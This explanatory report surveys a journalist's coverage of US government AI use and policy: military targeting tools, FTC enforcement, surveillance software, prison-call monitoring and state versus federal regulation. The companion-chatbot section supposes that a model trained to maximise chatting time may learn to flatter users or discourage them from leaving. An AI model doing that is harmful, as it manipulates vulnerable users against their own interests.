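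The company would place a copy of its model in a data centre accredited for classified work and train it there. The Pentagon would still own the data, though company staff with security clearances might see some of it in rare cases. The official expected the resulting models to be more accurate at certain military tasks. The Pentagon intended to test the idea first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

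Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and used to work on policy at OpenAI and Google, thought a careful set-up would make leaks to the public unlikely. He worried more about leaks inside the government. A conventional database can enforce rules about who may open each classified document, but a model blends what it has learned from all the files into one set of weights. If several departments share the model, someone in one of them might ask an innocent question and get back the name of another department's human source. One remedy is a separate model for each group with the same access, but that multiplies the cost and gives each model less to learn from.

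By September 2026 the Pentagon had begun early deployments of frontier models that Vincent's report on the move away from Anthropic called "military-tuned". This may be the plan O'Donnell described, but the phrase alone doesn't establish that anyone has trained a model on classified data. A company can also tune a model on unclassified manuals and satellite images, and the official said that stage would come first.

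### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The strongest argument for these systems comes from CSET, the Georgetown institute whose work O'Donnell drew on in 2025. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) starts with the experience of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps' first experiment with Maven Smart System, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, a team of 20 was using the system for targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

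Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think other military work could speed up as much. Planning a day of air strikes takes 72 hours, and the target list locks 36 hours before the aircraft fly. Adding a target after that means taking an aircraft from another mission, finding a replacement, and so on through the whole plan, which people can rarely do in the time left. Delivery companies use software to solve the same kind of problem all day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that assigning aircraft to targets could take a few hours, including human review, instead of 12 to 18. The main obstacle is that the software needs information, such as which pilots are qualified to use which missile, that squadrons often keep in their own spreadsheets.

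The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, makes the case against. In 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. Israeli analysts under pressure to quickly approve targets in Gaza failed to corroborate AI recommendations, according to press investigations. A 2024 White House memorandum set safeguards for AI in national security but lets agencies waive them when they would hinder critical operations. The military also can't easily inspect a company's proprietary algorithms for biases that make them mistake civilians for fighters.

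The figures on the two sides aren't comparable. "Twenty instead of 2,000" measures labour, and doesn't show whether the smaller team's work is accurate. The tank figures do measure accuracy, but for image recognition as it stood two years ago, so they are weak evidence of how accurate a chatbot is in 2026.

The two sides are closer on the risks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that people over-rely on computer-generated answers, that officers may stop cross-checking because they assume the system has done it, and that classifiers sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. They also expect pressure to cut the time and staff for judgement once the rest of the process speeds up. Their proposals give language models narrow jobs, such as preparing sanitised documents for allies, so even the strongest argument for AI decision support offers little backing for the practice O'Donnell's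 official described, asking a model which target to hit first. They think the quality of human oversight will largely determine whether the tools harm more civilians or fewer. The Brennan Center in effect replies that the testing office has been halved and most of the Pentagon's civilian protection work has closed.

### Maven after the war's first months

Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September 2026. The two counts may define users differently, but that probably doesn't account for such a large increase. The Pentagon's AI chief told Defense One that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems that the military used to analyse data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The Marine Corps, where O'Donnell's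 reporting on phase two began, expanded its access to Maven from 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

Most of those 100,000 people are presumably not choosing targets. For those who are, the next step is software agents, which carry out a series of tasks with less prompting than a chatbot needs. In June, Tucker (2026) described one such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, along with persistent concerns about how to govern it. Military leaders still promise that a person will make the final decision to strike, though Task & Purpose, a military news site, found that the extent of AI's role before that decision "remains fluid". If the options arrive in seconds, checking them will take up nearly all the remaining time, and the person doing the checking will be under pressure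 to go faster.

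## What has he reported about US AI policy under the second Trump administration?

O'Donnell's reporting on civilian AI policy covers the federal government both as a regulator of AI companies and as one of their customers. President Trump set the official position on 23 January 2025, in his first week back in office, when he signed an order telling agencies to revise or rescind earlier AI measures that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in the field, as DiResta (2026) recounts in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. O'Donnell mostly wrote about later developments that got little attention, such as those involving a consumer agency's old cases and the price of phone calls from prison.

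These stories are based largely on government documents and interviews with the companies selling the tools, so they are easier to check than his reporting on the war with Iran. They contain very little evidence about how well the tools work.

### The trade commission's old cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues companies that deceive their customers. Under President Biden, it took action against several that had exaggerated what their AI could do. In a July 2025 story, O'Donnell gave the example of Evolv, whose AI security scanners had failed to catch a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. Another company, IntelliVision, had claimed without good evidence that its facial recognition was free of racial and gender bias. The settlements stopped the claims and let some customers get out of their contracts, without severely damaging the companies.

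The White House published its AI Action Plan that month. It told the FTC to review the investigations it had begun under Biden, along with its past orders and settlements, and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In *What You May Have Missed About Trump's AI Action Plan*, his column the following week, O'Donnell described this as one of the important parts that hadn't made headlines. He thought it would weaken the FTC, a major AI watchdog that Trump was already attacking. Lawyers at Mintz similarly warned in *Does Trump's AI Action Plan Handcuff the FTC and Antitrust Enforcement?* (2025) that the review could undo protections against deceptive AI tools and privacy violations.

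The clearest result came in December 2025, when the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant. Rytr had offered a tool that turned a few words from a user into a product review with details the user had never supplied. The order banned the company from selling such a service. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the case as a commissioner, was chairman by 2025. The commission decided that the original complaint hadn't shown a violation of the law and that the order burdened innovation.

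But the FTC continued to police false claims about AI. In August 2025, a month after the plan came out, it finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when tests found it was 53% accurate. The difference between the Workado and Rytr cases fits the account in DiResta's *Where the FTC Stands on AI* (2026), a podcast by a consumer protection lawyer, that the agency plans no rules specific to AI and wants to pursue bad actors instead of the technology they use. Under this approach, a company is still at risk if it lies about its own product, but much safer if it sells a tool that others could easily use to deceive people. O'Donnell was right about the direction of policy, though the Rytr decision is much narrower than the wholesale rollback the plan made possible.

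Trump also threatened the commission's independence by firing its two Democratic members in March 2025. The lawsuit over one of them, *Trump v. Slaughter*, went to the Supreme Court. Lawfare explains that Congress designed the FTC to build expertise and study markets as well as to prosecute. An agency whose members the president can fire at will can still do those things, but it is less likely to bring a case the White House dislikes.

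### Cost-cutters and video generators

When the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was only weeks old, O'Donnell wrote that waste, fraud and abuse are different problems, and that AI has better prospects against some than others. For instance, it can pick out suspicious claims in a health programme like Medicare, but someone must then investigate them. *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, September 2025) argued that AI could have sped up the first review of disability claims, a backlog in which 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting. It warned that DOGE's cuts might instead double those deaths. In November 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation.

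His January 2026 story on the Department of Homeland Security had a firmer basis, an inventory of AI tools that the department had just released. The inventory listed the video generators Google Veo 3 and Adobe Firefly for editing public affairs material, and included an estimate that the department had between 100 and 1,000 licences. Immigration agencies within the department had been flooding social media with videos supporting mass deportation. Some looked AI-generated, but until then there had been no concrete evidence of which tools the department used. In the story, which Government Technology republished as *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*, O'Donnell cautioned that nobody could tell which company's tool had made a particular video, or whether AI had made it at all. Adobe can attach a label to generated videos, but the label doesn't always survive an upload to another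 site.

The White House hardly disputes that it uses such material. A week earlier it had posted a photograph of a woman arrested at an immigration protest, altered to make her appear to be sobbing. Huamani's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), an Associated Press article, takes its title from the White House's response to criticism and reports misinformation experts' objections to the practice. In his column the following week, O'Donnell argued that telling people what is fake, the usual remedy, works less well than experts had hoped. He cited an experiment in which people watched a deepfaked confession to a crime. Even those told it was fake relied on it when judging whether the person was guilty.

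### Tracking people without their faces

Marketplace (2025), which credited O'Donnell's reporting, reported that at least a dozen states limit facial recognition but no federal law does. Many of the limits apply to "biometric data", which generally means traits a person can't easily change, such as a face, a gait or a fingerprint. In May 2025 O'Donnell reported on Track, a tool from the video analytics company Veritone that tracks people by body size, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories instead. An officer enters a description, and the software finds matching people in recorded footage and assembles a timeline of their movements across cameras. The footage can come from body cameras, drones, YouTube or a resident's doorbell camera.

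Veritone had 400 customers for Track, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had been using it since August 2024. Its chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said openly that Track was meant to find suspects where the law forbids tracking faces or when their faces aren't visible. The company called Track a "culling tool" for getting through video faster.

Lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, who learned of Track from O'Donnell, thought it came close to facial recognition even though no single item it follows is biometric. Nathan Wessler gave the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter. Software that follows the outfit from camera to camera also follows the person. Wessler also expected police to search footage they would once have ignored because it showed no clear faces.

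The objection convincingly describes the gap in the law, but the evidence that police are using it is weaker. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) has a confident headline, but near the end O'Donnell wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had adopted Track where facial recognition is banned. He had also seen only the company's demonstration, which can't show how often the software confuses two people in similar coats.

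### A model trained on prisoners' calls

In December 2025 O'Donnell reported that Securus, the prison phone company, had trained AI models on its archive of recorded calls and was testing them on new conversations. Kevin Elder, its president, told him the work began in 2023. One model was trained on seven years of calls from the Texas prison system, and the company was building others for particular states and counties. Securus would not say where it was running the tests. Its customers include prisons, immigration detention centres and jails that hold people awaiting trial.

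The system scans phone and video calls, texts and emails for signs that somebody is planning a crime. Investigators can apply it to people they already suspect or to conversations chosen at random. It flags passages, a person reviews them, and anything that looks serious goes to the facility's investigators. Elder said the company's monitoring had helped disrupt human trafficking and gang activity, but Securus gave O'Donnell no example of a case the new models had uncovered.

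That omission matters because planned crimes are presumably rare among ordinary calls home. Suppose one call in 10,000 involves a plot, and a model catches 90% of the plots but wrongly flags 1% of innocent calls. In a million calls, it would find 90 of the 100 plots and flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. These figures are invented, and Securus may do better or worse. Without its real error rates, nobody outside the company can know how many families' conversations a stranger reads for each crime prevented.

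Inmates and the people they call hear a notice that the call is recorded. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, argued that hearing this notice isn't real consent to training an AI model, since inmates and the people they call have no other way to talk to each other. Most also pay for the calls. Securus replied that it was looking for broad patterns and not targeting individuals, but did not directly say whether an inmate could opt out.

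The most original part of the story is about who pays for monitoring inmates' calls. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, stopped them from charging inmates for most of the cost of recording and monitoring calls, which left prisons and jails to cover it. Sheriffs said they couldn't afford to, and Securus lobbied for a change while it was building its AI tools. In June 2025 Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to lead the FCC, postponed the reform and said that undoing it would encourage the use of safety tools that include advanced AI. On 28 October the commission voted to raise the caps on call prices and to let companies charge inmates for the cost of monitoring, including AI. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, said law enforcement should pay for security, not inmates' families. The new caps were due to take effect in April 2026.

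So a family can now help to pay for the software that monitors its calls. Officials argue that monitoring protects the public and that jails might otherwise cut back on phone access, which is a serious concern. This is a reason to fund monitoring, but it doesn't explain why the people with the least choice about using the service should pay for it.

### Sorting real victims from generated images

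In September 2025, O'Donnell reported that Homeland Security's Cyber Crimes Center had awarded Hive AI a $150,000 contract for software that estimates whether an image is AI-generated. He learned of the contract from a heavily redacted government filing. Investigators of child sexual abuse need to reach children who are in danger now, and the large number of synthetic images makes those children harder to find. According to the filing, reported incidents involving generative AI rose 1,325% in 2024.

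The usual tools compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so they can recognise an old image but can't show whether a new one depicts a real child. Hive's detector instead identifies patterns that image generators leave in the pixels. The company had not trained it specifically on abuse images, and its chief executive, Kevin Guo, said it didn't need to because the patterns carry over from one subject to another. To justify skipping competitive bids, the government cited a University of Chicago study in which Hive's detector beat four rivals. That study tested artwork, so it is only indirect support.

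Mistaking a real image for a synthetic one is much worse than the reverse, because it may move a child in danger down the queue, while the opposite error loses an investigator time. An image can also be partly both, because offenders use AI to alter photographs of real children. The need for detection has grown since then, and Fortune (2026) reported that AI makes it significantly harder for investigators to determine whether a child is in active danger. O'Donnell described the Hive contract as a three-month trial, and no public results have settled whether the detector is good enough for the job.

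### Companion chatbots

In *AI companions are the final stage of digital addiction* (8 April 2025), O'Donnell wrote about chatbots that play a friend or lover. California state senator Steve Padilla was about to present a bill on them with Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI. Her teenage son had killed himself after a relationship with a chatbot on the company's platform.

Besides dangerous replies, such as instructions for suicide, O'Donnell wrote about how AI companions hold people's attention. Social media does this by offering other people's approval, whereas a companion provides the approval itself, at any hour and without criticism. If a developer trains the model to maximise time spent chatting, it may learn to flatter users or discourage them from leaving. Character.AI received 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google's estimated search volume, according to a paper he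 cited by researchers at Google DeepMind, the Oxford Internet Institute and elsewhere. The comparison is a little unfair, since one conversation can contain dozens of messages. Long sessions show that people like the product, but not that it harms them.

He thought lawmakers were ill-equipped to respond, but they moved faster than he expected. Padilla's bill, SB 243, became law on 13 October 2025 (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025). It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. The governor vetoed a stricter bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which O'Donnell had also mentioned. In Congress, the proposed GUARD Act would go further by requiring companies to verify users' ages, with the aim of keeping children off companion chatbots altogether. Deseret News (2026) argued for it by citing Ani, a companion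 whose system instructions call for an "extremely jealous personality", which is close to the design O'Donnell had warned about.

The main objection to bans is that they are too broad. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that they often cover general chatbots as well, block legitimate uses and force companies into problematic age checks. ITIF prefers better parental controls. O'Donnell wrote about age checks in January 2026, as OpenAI was introducing software that predicts whether a user is a minor. Adults wrongly classified as minors have to send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, so protecting children reduces everyone else's privacy.

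Most of the new rules still address only the part of the problem that O'Donnell thought had already received the most attention. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) distinguishes between harms caused by missing guardrails, addictive design and disruption to children's social skills, and finds that most legislation focuses on the guardrails.

### Washington against the states

Companion chatbots are also the area where the administration has been most willing to let states regulate. Elsewhere it wants a single, light national policy. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025). That December, Trump tried again to curb state AI laws, this time by executive order. The order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from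 those with "onerous" ones, as In These Times' *The Serious Risks of Trump's Executive Order Curbing State Regulation of AI* explains. Its child-safety exemption applies to the national law that officials are asked to draft and doesn't expressly rule out lawsuits over state child-safety laws.

The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold the country back in its competition with China. Tech Policy Press reported that governors and members of both parties objected, partly because Congress had passed so little to replace the state laws. Legal experts told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) that the order rested on a flimsy reading of the Constitution.

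The dispute returned to the FTC in July 2026, when the commission proposed a policy statement warning that a company could break the law against deceptive practices by designing a chatbot to avoid discriminatory outputs. The commission suggested that complying with Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law might expose a company to federal liability, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). It was proposing a broad reading of the deceptive-practices law, although it had earlier decided that it overreached in applying the same statute to Rytr.

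By September, the leaders of the major AI companies were asking for urgent federal legislation. In *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) quote Trump's reply that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. They also cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". In *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, Hallas (2026) expected a fight with Congress as well as the industry.

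The White House uses the rivalry with China to justify overriding the states, and O'Donnell has written more about that rivalry than about the states. The magazine's Italian edition carried two of his pieces on the subject in the summer of 2026. In the first, he described how Kimi and other free Chinese models had split Trump's allies on AI. The second covered the FCC's ban on foreign-made humanoid robots, a much heavier restriction than any the administration has placed on American AI companies.
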